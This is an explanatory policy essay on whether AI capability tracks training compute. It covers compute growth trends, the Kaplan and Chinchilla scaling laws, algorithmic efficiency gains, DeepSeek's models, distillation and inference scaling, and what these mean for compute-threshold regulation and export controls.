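Epoch AI treats the 2022 study as its own earlier work, so its later figures are updates rather than an independent check. In May 2024, with three times as many estimates, it found that training compute had grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010. For the period after February 2022, it found 4.4-fold annual growth, but the 90% interval, 1.5 to 11.8, was too wide to reliably distinguish a slowdown from a return to the 2018 pace. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives fivefold annual growth for frontier language models since 2020.

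| Estimate | Systems | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | 15 well-known, compute-heavy systems | 2012–2017 | 3.4 months | about 12-fold |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | 98 milestone systems | 2010–2022 | 5.6 months | 4.4-fold |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | 16 unusually large systems | 2015–2022 | 9.9 months | 2.3-fold |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Notable models | 2010–2024 | 5.9 months | 4.1-fold |
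| Epoch AI, 2026 | Frontier language models | 2020–2026 | 5.2 months | 5-fold |

Estimates of training compute are weakest for the newest models. In 2018, Amodei and Hernandez could read developers' accounts of how they had trained their systems. But companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts or training times for several of their most compute-heavy systems, according to *Research and Development*, a chapter of Stanford HAI's yearly AI Index.

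Epoch AI labels its estimates by how much evidence supports them. It rates its Grok-3 estimate of 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP high-precision because it had the training time, the hardware, and public statements from xAI and Musk. Its GPT-4.5 estimate of 6.4 × 10^25 is low-precision, and its Claude Opus 4 estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 is "speculative". It gives no figure for OpenAI's o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but guesses that both exceeded 10^25.

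Grok-3 was the first model in the database above 10^26 operations, in February 2025. Epoch AI projects that there will be about 30 by the start of 2027. In September 2026, however, its largest known run was still Grok 4, which was more than a year old. If the fivefold trend had continued from Grok 4, the largest run of autumn 2026 would have used roughly 4 × 10^27 operations. Either some company has done a run of that size without disclosing it, or growth in single runs has slowed. Outsiders can't currently tell which, even though the main attraction of compute was that people could count it.

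### Whether the spending pays, and whether it can last

The growth figures measure only part of the increase in developers' spending on training. They don't measure whether the spending buys better models or whether the growth will continue, though people have taken them to mean both. Epoch AI found that final training runs used a minority of research computing at the three companies where it could compare the two, so the trend leaves out most research computing. Total capacity also grew very fast. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power rose 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, though by 2025 about half of it was serving users.

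Most of the growth in compute per model comes from higher spending. Epoch estimates that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year and that the compute a dollar buys in AI chips rises about 1.5-fold. These multiply to slightly more than fivefold a year, in line with the measured growth.

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at GovAI, drew a more pessimistic lesson from the 2018 post than OpenAI did. *On AI and Compute*, a reply on the EA Forum, summarizes his argument that if recent progress had required such huge increases in compute, then each increase had achieved less than people thought, and adding more might not advance the field as much as they hoped. The growth figure is compatible with both readings. Judging whether the spending is worthwhile requires separate evidence on performance, which is the subject of scaling laws.

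Later cases don't settle the question either. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 learned from more data in its main training phase than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Some people suspect that xAI lacked other companies' improvements in method. If so, Grok 4 is a poor test of the effect of compute, because its methods differed too.

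When a developer discloses too little about a model, Epoch often estimates the model's training compute from its benchmark scores. For models whose compute is known, this method is off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is accurate enough for a trend spanning many powers of ten. But because these estimates assume that better scores mean more compute, they can't be used as evidence that more compute produces better scores. Epoch's database is therefore little help on that question for the newest closed models.

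Longer training runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, according to Epoch AI, with developers lengthening runs by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense, a limit that developers would reach around 2027 on current trends. They could compensate by using more chips at once.

Epoch AI finds that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, half the rate of training compute. If both rates held, the largest training run's share of new chips would double every year. This could continue for a while, because the leading developers still use a minority of the world's AI chips and can buy a larger share. After that, Epoch AI expects their growth to depend on how fast the whole industry can produce chips, and speeding that up would take "dramatic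 economic changes" because AI capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year. Its November 2026 dashboard nevertheless describes the current trends as likely to continue through 2030.

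## Scaling laws and the premise that capability depends on compute

A 2019 essay and three sets of experiments published between 2020 and 2022 supported the claim that growth in training compute was causing AI to improve. The growth alone did not establish this, because AI could have been improving for other reasons. People writing about AI governance soon cited the essay and the experiments.

### Sutton's essay

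Rich Sutton, a computer scientist known for his work on reinforcement learning, reviewed 70 years of AI research in a short essay, *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton 2019). He argued that general methods that can use ever more computation had beaten methods that build in human knowledge "by a large margin".

Sutton gives four examples of methods that rely on computation overtaking methods built on human knowledge. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of chess. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract, and in computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed features. Sutton thought researchers kept making the mistake of building in human knowledge because they worked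 as if the available computation were fixed. If it were, adding such knowledge would be one of the only ways to improve a program. It helps for a few years, but then progress stalls, and by then computation is cheap enough for a simpler method to overtake it.

Sutton picked his four cases with hindsight and didn't look for cases where heavy computation had failed. The essay also explains which kind of method wins over decades, and it does so mainly by the falling price of computation. That price falls for everyone, including people whom a government might want to stop. Anyone who uses the essay to argue for controlling chips therefore needs a further premise, that at any given moment the amount of compute separates the leaders from the rest.

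### What ten times the compute buys

In January 2020, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI quantified the relationship in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained many language models, with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters (weights), on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of text. A token is a word or a piece of one. The models learned to predict the next token, and the group measured their loss, which is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss means better prediction.

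With plenty of text, and with compute divided as well as possible between a bigger model and more training, the loss followed a simple formula:

L = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.05

The loss is proportional to C^−0.05, where C is the training compute in petaflop/s-days. Ten times the compute therefore cuts the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times the compute (2^20).

At 3,640 petaflop/s-days, the compute OpenAI would soon use to train GPT-3, the formula gives a loss of about 1.76. A model with that loss assigns the correct token a geometric average probability of about 17%. With ten times the compute, this rises to about 21%. The absolute numbers depend on how the developer divides text into tokens.

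People were persuaded to spend more despite this poor rate of return because the relationship was so regular. The formula fitted across eight orders of magnitude of compute, and choices such as the number of layers hardly mattered. A developer could train small models cheaply and predict the loss of a large one before paying for it. The researchers also set the compute themselves, so their experiments are much better evidence of cause than a chart of famous systems by date.

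### GPT-3 as a test of the prediction

OpenAI then acted on the scaling laws by training GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters as the largest model in the earlier experiments. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3 that May, credits Kaplan and McCandlish with predicting that a giant language model would keep improving and with using the scaling laws to help choose its size.

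Its training compute follows from a rule of thumb:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token, tripled because training includes a backward pass. For GPT-3:

6 × 174.6 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP

The rule leaves out one step of the calculation, called attention, which usually takes less than a tenth of the total.

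OpenAI trained eight versions of GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each on about 300 billion tokens. The largest took 1,400 times the compute of the smallest. The loss kept falling much as the scaling laws predicted, though Brown and colleagues thought the curve might be starting to bend. More importantly, average accuracy on 42 benchmarks rose with size, and fastest when the prompt included a few worked examples. GPT-3 could do three-digit arithmetic and unscramble words without any further training.

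On some tasks, such as judging whether one sentence implies another, GPT-3 did little better than chance. Asked to unscramble words spelled backwards, it got 0.4% right. The team also found that a bug had left some test material in the training text, and dropped the affected tests because retraining would have cost too much.

Others credited scale with the new abilities. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that participants in a workshop on GPT-3 found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from a larger model and more data. Several expected the trend to continue well beyond GPT-3. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) made the causal claim directly: "This increase in scale leads to surprising behavior". The eight versions support this for many tasks. They can't separate the effects of model size and compute,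 which rose together, but the distinction doesn't matter for a policy on chips because a bigger model takes more chips anyway.

### Chinchilla

Kaplan and colleagues had also advised developers with ten times the compute to make the model about five times larger and use only about twice as much text. Developers largely followed this advice, and trained GPT-3 and several larger models after it on roughly 300 billion tokens each.

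*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) concluded that the 2020 advice on how to divide compute between model size and training text was wrong. The DeepMind team trained over 400 models and found that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion, so ten times the compute should go into a model about three times larger, trained on about three times as much text. They traced the disagreement partly to the learning rate, which sets how much the weights change at each step. Developers lower it as a run goes on. The 2020 experiments used a schedule of the same length for every run and took the results for shorter runs from partway through. A model stopped partway through a long schedule does worse than one trained on a schedule made for the shorter run, so short runs looked less useful than they were. Most of the 2020 models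 were also much smaller than DeepMind's.

The new rule was about 20 tokens for every parameter, so the rule for compute gives 6 × N × 20N, or 120N², where N is the number of parameters. Under this rule, the best model for GPT-3's compute budget would have had about 51 billion parameters, less than a third of the number OpenAI chose, and would have needed about a trillion tokens.

To test the rule, DeepMind trained a model called Chinchilla with the same amount of compute as its earlier model Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Training Chinchilla took about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP (6 × 70 billion parameters × 1.4 trillion tokens). The table compares it with three larger models on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, and LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Microsoft and Nvidia developed MT-NLG.

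| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute by the rule (FLOP) | MMLU | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 | 43.9% | 76.2% |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 | 60.0% | 74.5% |
| MT-NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 8.6 × 10^23 | not given | 76.6% |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 67.6% | 77.4% |

The rule is only approximate. DeepMind's own count for Gopher was 5.76 × 10^23, about 15% above the figure in the table.

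Chinchilla beat Gopher by 7.6 points on MMLU with almost the same compute. It also beat MT-NLG, which used nearly 50% more compute, on LAMBADA and on all but one of a set of common-sense tests. Chinchilla scored 24 points higher than GPT-3 on MMLU with less than twice the compute. The 2020 formula predicts that this much extra compute would lower the loss by only 3%. Either a slightly lower loss greatly improves performance, or most of the gain came from something other than compute. The comparison with Gopher shows that at least some of it did.

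*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that switching to the new allocation was equivalent to using 1.75 times the compute for a model the size of GPT-2, and four times for one the size of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledged that they had only two comparable runs at large scale. Their result was consistent with the general claim, since loss still fell predictably with compute, and developers could use the new rule to get more out of each chip.

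### How strategists used the results

Hwang made the governance argument in 2018 and Khan in 2019, before the scaling laws were published, so these experiments supported a view that people already held. The strategists and the scaling researchers also overlapped. Girish Sastry and Jack Clark co-wrote the GPT-3 paper, for which Clark led the analysis of ethical impacts, and Kaplan and colleagues thanked Clark for feedback. Both strategists knew the evidence well, and they worked for OpenAI, whose strategy it supported.

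Lennart Heim, later a lead author of the 2024 paper on compute governance, explicitly linked capability to compute in *Transformative AI and Compute* (2021), a series of posts written at Stanford. Heim drew on Sutton's essay and on the "scaling hypothesis" of the essayist Gwern Branwen, who held that once researchers have a suitable architecture, training larger networks is enough to produce more sophisticated behavior. Heim cited the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 as an example of such scaling and concluded that "an increase in compute leads to more capable and potentially unsafe systems".

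Heim gave an unusual reason for governing compute. He wrote that developers might be able to make a system safer with better data or algorithms, but that they could only use more or less compute. He guessed that compute therefore couldn't help make a system safe, and that governance could use it through measures such as regulating access. He called the work exploratory and said the relative importance of compute, data and algorithms was unclear, although he thought experts agreed that compute mattered at least as much as the other two.

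The experiments support Heim's sentence about more capable systems, since they showed that extra compute improves a model. But a government that limits access to compute wants to know who will have the most capable models and whether everyone else will stay behind. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues wrote more cautiously that the most general and capable models "tend to be trained with the most compute". They also acknowledged that studying deep learning, which uses far more compute than some other kinds of AI, biased their analysis toward finding compute important.

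### Three claims, and the policies that need them

By 2022 the three possible meanings of the premise had very uneven evidence behind them:

| Claim | Evidence by 2022 | What needs it |
|---|---|---|
| (a) More compute lowers a model's error | Strong, for one family of language models | Any policy on compute, though it justifies none by itself |
| (b) The strongest models need the most compute | Good over large differences in compute, poor over small ones | Monitoring the largest training runs; keeping a rival behind |
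| (c) A given capability stays expensive | None; Chinchilla was evidence against it | A fixed legal threshold meant to catch a dangerous ability; lasting denial |

More compute would have improved either MT-NLG or Chinchilla, but a regulator who ranked the two by compute would have put the weaker model first. Ranking by compute works when the differences in compute are large. Nobody in 2022 could match GPT-3 with a thousandth of its compute, and Sastry and colleagues note that the first groups to replicate GPT-3 either had a lot of compute or had large grants from those who did.

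The experiments did not support (c). They measured the effect of adding compute to a given method, and Chinchilla's gains came from a better training method. Strategists cited Sutton's essay for the importance of compute, but its argument relies on compute getting cheaper, which is a reason to doubt that any capability stays expensive.

### Three objections

The scaling laws predict a model's loss, which measures how well it guesses the next token, rather than the abilities that worry governance strategists. Kaplan and colleagues left open whether lower loss would bring better performance on useful tasks, and warned that smooth improvement in loss might hide sudden changes in ability. GPT-3 showed that performance did improve on many tasks. Sudden changes are still a problem for regulators, who can't predict from a FLOP count which ability will appear at which size. Some researchers think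 the jumps are partly an illusion, since a test that gives no credit for a near miss makes steady progress look sudden. Others reply that in practice an answer often has to be exactly right to be useful. For someone setting a threshold, the reply is the stronger argument, because a pathogen recipe that almost works would not cause a disaster.

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, based a series of essays about scaling on the fact that improvements in AI require exponentially more compute. This follows from the 2020 formula, and it is both a drawback and an advantage for anyone who wants to hold a rival back. A country with a tenth of the chips would have a loss only about 12% higher, but it couldn't close the gap with chips alone unless it found ten times as many.

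Whether 12% is a lot depends on how much of the loss anyone could ever remove. Text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect model would have some loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, therefore writes the law with a floor:

L = L∞ + A × C^−α

L∞ is the loss that no amount of compute can remove, and A and α are constants that researchers fit to the data. If L∞ were 1.5 (an invented figure), reducing the loss from 1.76 to 1.57 would remove almost three quarters of the avoidable loss. The same work warns that the exponent differs between regimes and treats scaling laws as local descriptions of data, so they don't support confident extrapolation.

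The objection the researchers took most seriously was that text may run out. The 2020 recipe added so little text as compute grew that the formula would eventually predict a lower loss than the text could support. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that their laws would fail at or before about 10,000 petaflop/s-days, give or take a factor of ten, which they described as many orders of magnitude away. Four months later, GPT-3 used more than a third of that compute. Progress continued past the predicted limit, as GPT-4 used about 70 times the compute of GPT-3 and was far better.

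The Chinchilla rule avoids this contradiction by using much more text. At 10^26 operations, the threshold in the 2023 executive order, the rule gives a model of about 900 billion parameters trained on 18 trillion tokens, 13 times as many as Chinchilla was trained on. Hoffmann and colleagues model the loss as a floor plus two terms, one that shrinks as the model grows and one that shrinks as the text grows. If the amount of text stays fixed, so does the last term, however many chips the developer buys. None of their runs reused text, so they couldn't say how much repetition would help.

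Developers also don't always use compute to get the best possible model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the Chinchilla rule is optimal only for minimizing loss on a fixed training budget. A company with millions of users may prefer to train a smaller model on far more text than the rule recommends, because a small model is cheaper to run. Two companies with equal training compute can therefore deliberately build quite different models.

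### Whether the strongest models still take the most compute

By 2025 people in the field were arguing over whether larger runs of pre-training, the phase in which a model learns to predict text, were still worthwhile. The GPT-3 paper had already said that scaling up pure prediction "is likely to hit limits", and it suggested fine-tuning with reinforcement learning as one of several remedies. Developers have since spent a growing share of their training budgets on reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics or code, and training reinforces whatever led to a right answer.

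GPT-5, released in August 2025, was a better model than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released earlier that year, but it reportedly took less training compute. This is the reverse of what (b) predicts, even within one company. Grok 4 is stronger evidence against (b). Epoch AI estimates that it took about eight times the compute of GPT-4.5, so it took more than eight times that of GPT-5 if both the estimates and the reports are right, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than GPT-5. Ranking models by compute had already failed in 2022 over a gap of less than a factor of two, but this gap was about a factor of eight.

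Even if xAI lacked other companies' methods, as suspected, (b) still fails. A regulator who monitors the largest training runs sees how much compute they use but not their methods, and in the summer of 2025 that regulator would have paid the most attention to the wrong model.

GPT-5 can also be read in a way that favors the premise. Reinforcement learning was new at this scale and early runs were small, so a modest budget could produce a large gain. On this reading, once companies spend as much on it as on pre-training, further gains will again require much bigger budgets, and total compute will again be a reasonable guide to capability. This seems likely, and it fits Sutton, who named learning as one of the two methods that keep improving with more computation. The 2020 and 2022 formulas don't settle the question because they describe the loss in predicting text, so experiments are needed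 to find out how well reinforcement learning scales.

Indices that combine many benchmarks have kept rising through 2026, yet for more than a year Grok 4 remained the largest publicly known training run. Perhaps some company has secretly done much larger runs, or perhaps models have improved without them. On its *AI scaling* page, Epoch AI attributes consistently better performance to the combined scale-up of compute, power and data. That is true over the whole history of the field, but it is too broad to distinguish between these explanations.

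The link between compute and capability appears stronger when measured by a company's total spending than by the size of a single training run. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. No developer is known to have built one of the very best models without access to a great many chips. However, part of this money pays for serving customers, and a company with a good model gets more customers, so some of the spending is a result of capability. Export controls try to limit a country's total supply of chips, so they rely on the company-wide pattern, which still holds fairly well. A rule that counts the operations in one training run relies on the narrower link between a single model's training compute and its capability, which has been unreliable since 2025.

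## The falling compute cost of a given capability

A fixed legal compute threshold makes sense only if a dangerous ability continues to require a lot of compute. OpenAI published evidence against this assumption in May 2020. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that matching the performance of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, took 44 times less compute with 2019 methods than it had in 2012.

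Algorithmic efficiency improves when a given level of performance takes less compute. To track it, Hernandez and Brown fixed the performance and measured the compute. Their target was 79.1% "top-5 accuracy" on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, meaning that the right label was among the model's five best guesses for 79.1% of the pictures. For most of the newer networks, they took public code, trained until the network reached the target, and multiplied the operations per image by the number of images processed. The most efficient network of 2019, Google's EfficientNet, needed 22 times fewer passes through the data than AlexNet, and each pass took half the arithmetic. With this 44-fold gain, the two graphics cards that took five to six days to train AlexNet would have needed about three hours.

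A 44-fold gain over seven years means the required compute halved about every 16 months. Moore's law would have given an 11-fold gain in hardware over the same period, and the two gains multiply.

The exact figure depends on arbitrary choices. AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 passes through the data, but its developers made 90. If they had stopped at 62, the measured gain would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the schedule for lowering the newer networks' learning rates, which often raised the measured gain by a factor of two to four. Still, they thought their method probably understated progress, because it covers only gains made after someone has built a system with the ability in question. They guessed that scaling up an early game-playing program to AlphaGo's level could have taken 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo did, a saving the method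 leaves out. In machine translation they found a 61-fold gain in three years.

### Estimates for language models

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and MIT estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 14 months. Retraining hundreds of old language models would have been too expensive, so they estimated the trend statistically. They used the Chinchilla formula, in which loss falls as the model and its training text grow, and assumed that a year of better methods has the same effect as enlarging the model and the text by some constant factor. They estimated that factor from 231 models.

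That works out to a 2.8-fold gain per year, usually rounded to three, but the interval runs from 1.8 to 5.3. Over three years, that range implies a reduction in compute of between 6-fold and nearly 150-fold. The estimate covers only pre-training, so it leaves out reinforcement learning and everything else developers do to a model afterward.

The gains also do not seem to arrive at a steady pace. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the gain, measured on a logarithmic scale at 2023 levels of compute, to the switch from the LSTM, an older type of network, to the transformer. Most of the rest came from Chinchilla, which divided compute better between model and text. The gains depended on scale too. At 10^16 operations, a tiny amount by current standards, all the improvements together might give only a 20-fold saving. Someone with little compute therefore benefits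 less from published methods than the average trend suggests.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that the compute needed for a given capability falls several-fold each year, "possibly even ten times or more". It adds that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. It also suggests that much of the progress may come from better training data rather than better algorithms.

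The highest estimate comes from MIRI, which also published Barnett's paper. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) fits a trend to the most compute-efficient models of 2023 to 2025 and finds that the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability fell 16- to 60-fold a year. The estimate includes improvements made after pre-training, which is reasonable because a regulator cares about the finished model. But it probably overstates the trend, because later developers tune their models harder to the benchmarks and more of the test questions have leaked into training data. Later models also use more compute on each answer, so some of the apparent saving has only moved from training to use.

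Suppose a developer first achieves a capability with 10^26 operations, the threshold in the 2023 executive order. The table shows how many operations the same capability would take three years later at four rates of decline. The costs are based on the $450 per petaflop/s-day that Lohn and Musser took from Google's cloud prices in 2022, and they don't account for chips getting cheaper.

| Yearly gain | Division over three years | Compute needed (FLOP) | Cost at the 2022 price |
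|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 27 | 3.7 × 10^24 | $19 million |
| 6-fold | 216 | 4.6 × 10^23 | $2.4 million |
| 16-fold | 4,096 | 2.4 × 10^22 | $127,000 |
| 60-fold | 216,000 | 4.6 × 10^20 | $2,400 |

At the same price, the starting cost is about $520 million, so even the slowest rate moves the capability from the budget of a technology giant to that of a mid-sized company. At the sixfold rate, which lies between the older estimate and Epoch AI's upper figure, the run is not much bigger than GPT-3's. The last row is hard to believe, because nobody knows whether catch-up at that speed can continue for three years, or for how many abilities. But the policy problem doesn't depend on that row, since a threshold of 10^26 would miss the capability after one year at any of these rates.

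### The reply that the leaders also move ahead

Supporters of compute governance knew about this trend. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, accepted it and argued that it leaves the largest developers in front. (This Brown is Nicholas Brown of RAND, not the Tom Brown of OpenAI.) They write a model's performance p as

p = f_a(f_h(i))

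where i is the money spent on compute, f_h converts money into operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. Better chips improve f_h and better methods improve f_a. As a result, a given performance costs less each year, which they call the access effect. A given budget also buys more performance each year, which they call the performance effect.

Pilz and colleagues imagine a technology giant, a smaller company and an individual, each with a constant budget. The giant is the first to train a model with some new ability. A few years later the smaller company can do it, and eventually the individual can too. By then the giant has moved on to abilities that neither of the others has. In practice the giant's budget also grows faster than the others' and its researchers keep some improvements secret, so its lead may widen. Evidence that new methods help most at large scale supports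 this argument.

Pilz and colleagues conclude that governments should concentrate on the largest users of compute, who will normally encounter a dangerous ability first. This gives a government time to test for the ability, warn others and prepare. The same head start can also be a reason to restrict a rival state's chips, if what matters is having better AI than the rival, as it may in intelligence work or in attacking and defending computer networks. They point out that even a small advantage can matter a great deal in zero-sum competition.

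The reply fails if the danger begins at a fixed level of ability. A model that is dangerous because it can design a pathogen stays dangerous after the leaders have built a better one. Pilz and colleagues concede this, giving the example of a very capable protein model that can't find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker model. They want governments to act early on abilities that favor the attacker, possibly by restricting their spread. Compute controls can delay that spread but can't stop it if the compute needed keeps falling.

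The leaders also lose their advantage once better performance stops being useful. Programs for reading handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and spending a thousand times more has brought no useful improvement since. The argument also holds only if others must train their own models. Once a large developer publishes its weights or a thief copies them, whoever obtains them has the capability without paying for the training.

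### DeepSeek's V3 and R1

The release of two Chinese models turned this argument into a public controversy. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1, built by further training V3 to reason at length before it answers, in January 2025. DeepSeek's technical report gave V3's training cost as about $5.6 million, based on 2.8 million hours of chip time at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The chips were H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the American export rules of 2022.

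DeepSeek's cost figure for V3 covers only the final training run, priced at an hourly rental rate. DeepSeek stated that it excluded earlier research and experiments, and it also leaves out salaries and the cost of building a cluster. DeepSeek later published a figure of $294,000 for R1, which covers the extra training that turned V3 into R1 but not the training of V3 itself. Many people compared these numbers with the total budgets of American laboratories, which made the cost gap look far larger than it was.

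Critics of the controls took the two models as a sign that the best chips mattered less than Washington assumed, but defenders thought the models were roughly what the trend predicted. In January 2025 Amodei, who was calling for tighter controls and whose company competes with DeepSeek, argued that V3 lay on the existing curve of falling costs. Defenders could also quote DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who had said in 2024 that his company's problem was access to advanced chips, not money.

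Figures that Epoch AI published in May 2026 allow a rough check. They give estimated training compute and a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 133 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (updated version) | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 142 |
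| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5, from China's Moonshot | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

V3 scored higher than GPT-4 with less than a sixth of the compute, 21 months later. That is an efficiency gain of about 2.8-fold a year, or somewhat more allowing for V3's better score. It matches the rate Ho and colleagues had estimated before V3 existed. The defenders were right that V3 was no great surprise, but because it fits this trend, it is also evidence that the compute needed for a given capability falls over time.

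Later releases are better evidence for the critics. Between V3 and V3.2, in less than a year, DeepSeek's score rose 13 points while its training compute grew by about a quarter. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about 8 points higher than GPT-5, released eight months earlier. Kimi K2.5 roughly matched Grok 4 with about a ninetieth of the compute. The scores are uncertain by several points, the estimate of Grok 4's compute is speculative, and Grok 4 used its compute poorly. The DeepSeek comparison also overstates the gain, because V3 was scored without long reasoning and V3.2 with it. Even with a large discount for these problems, these developers made a lot of progress with nearly constant training compute.

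DeepSeek may not have been able to do the same with few chips. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, which uses V3 as a real example of progress with frozen compute, sorts improvements by whether they depend on scale. It credits the transformer with a 10- to 50-fold gain at large scale, while some other innovations gave no benefit, or did harm, with little compute. A company with few chips might test such an idea, see no gain and drop it. DeepSeek had enough chips to run experiments at a useful size and could also read others' published work.

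### Copying a model through its answers

A developer can also train its model on the output of a stronger one, a method called distillation. It sends the stronger model large numbers of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. These answers are clean training text on the subjects the developer chose, and if they include the stronger model's reasoning, they also show how to work through a problem. The developer avoids much of the trial and error that the stronger model's developer paid for.

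Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports a widespread belief that Chinese laboratories made much of their recent progress this way, which several of the leading ones deny. If the belief is correct, the table understates the compute those models required, because it leaves out the compute used to develop the models they learned from. The MIRI estimate would have the same problem, as it would partly measure how fast followers can copy.

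Distillation weakens the case for compute governance less than it first seems to, because it requires a stronger model to copy from and so is a poor way to overtake anyone. A state that wants to stay ahead of a rival can tolerate some distillation as long as its own developers keep improving their models. Distillation is a much more serious problem when a government wants to delay the spread of a dangerous ability at a fixed level, because it speeds up that spread. It also weakens the claim that chips are the only practical point of control, because the owner of the stronger model decides who may query it and can cut off customers who seem to be copying it.

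Anthropic described stronger defenses against distillation in October 2026, and developers now commonly hide their models' full reasoning. Tom's Hardware suggests that such measures could widen the gap between Chinese and Western models from 3–6 months to about nine months. It also cites tighter US rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies. Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer, had reportedly delayed releases because it lacked these chips. Because the two changes came together, it will be hard to tell which one caused any widening of the gap.

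### More compute for each answer

Compute can also improve answers after training, as it did for o1. A user can let a model reason for longer, or run it many times on the same problem and keep the best result. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) explains that this took off only in 2024 because earlier models gained little from extra computing time. Training with reinforcement learning then made models much better at using it. A smaller model can now emulate a larger one by computing for longer.

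A capability may need 10^26 operations of training if the model must answer quickly, but much less if the user is willing to wait longer and pay more for each answer. A single training figure therefore does not fully describe what the capability requires.

Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* argues that the consequences depend on where the extra computing happens. If it happens when customers use a capable model, each use becomes expensive. Publishing or stealing a model's weights would then matter less, because anyone who had them would still need many chips to get the best results. The first AI systems to match people would also have less immediate effect, since they might cost too much to run in large numbers. Compute would remain important, but a rule that counted only training operations would miss the computing done when models are used.

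The extra computing could instead happen inside the laboratory, as part of training. In iterated distillation and amplification, a developer lets a model reason for a long time, trains a new version to reach the same answers quickly, and repeats the process with the new version. Ord considers this a possible route to AI systems that improve themselves. In this case, the largest holders of chips would keep their advantage and their training runs would grow again, though the computing involved would be harder to count.

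*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* differs from Ord on how extra computing affects open models. It predicts that extra computing will bring openly available models closer to the secret ones, so that malicious people could use them without having to get around a company's safeguards. Both effects are possible, and which is larger depends on how much computing a harmful task takes.

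The need for chips has so far given very little protection against hacking, because an attack costs so little to run. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, gives the cost of letting a model attack a simulated company network, a job the institute thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. A run cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with Zhipu's open model GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, and only DeepSeek V4 Pro fell clearly short. Ord's effect would matter for harms that need thousands of times as much computing.

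*Beyond Training* (2026) finds that writers on the subject increasingly agree that training compute thresholds are still useful for deciding which models to examine, but are not enough on their own.

### How far behind the open models are

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, most directly show how long a capability stays with the developers who reached it first. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, it took more than a year for an open model, Meta's Llama 3, to match GPT-4 on one benchmark. DeepSeek's R1 came out four months after the first version of o1 but didn't fully catch up with it on that benchmark.

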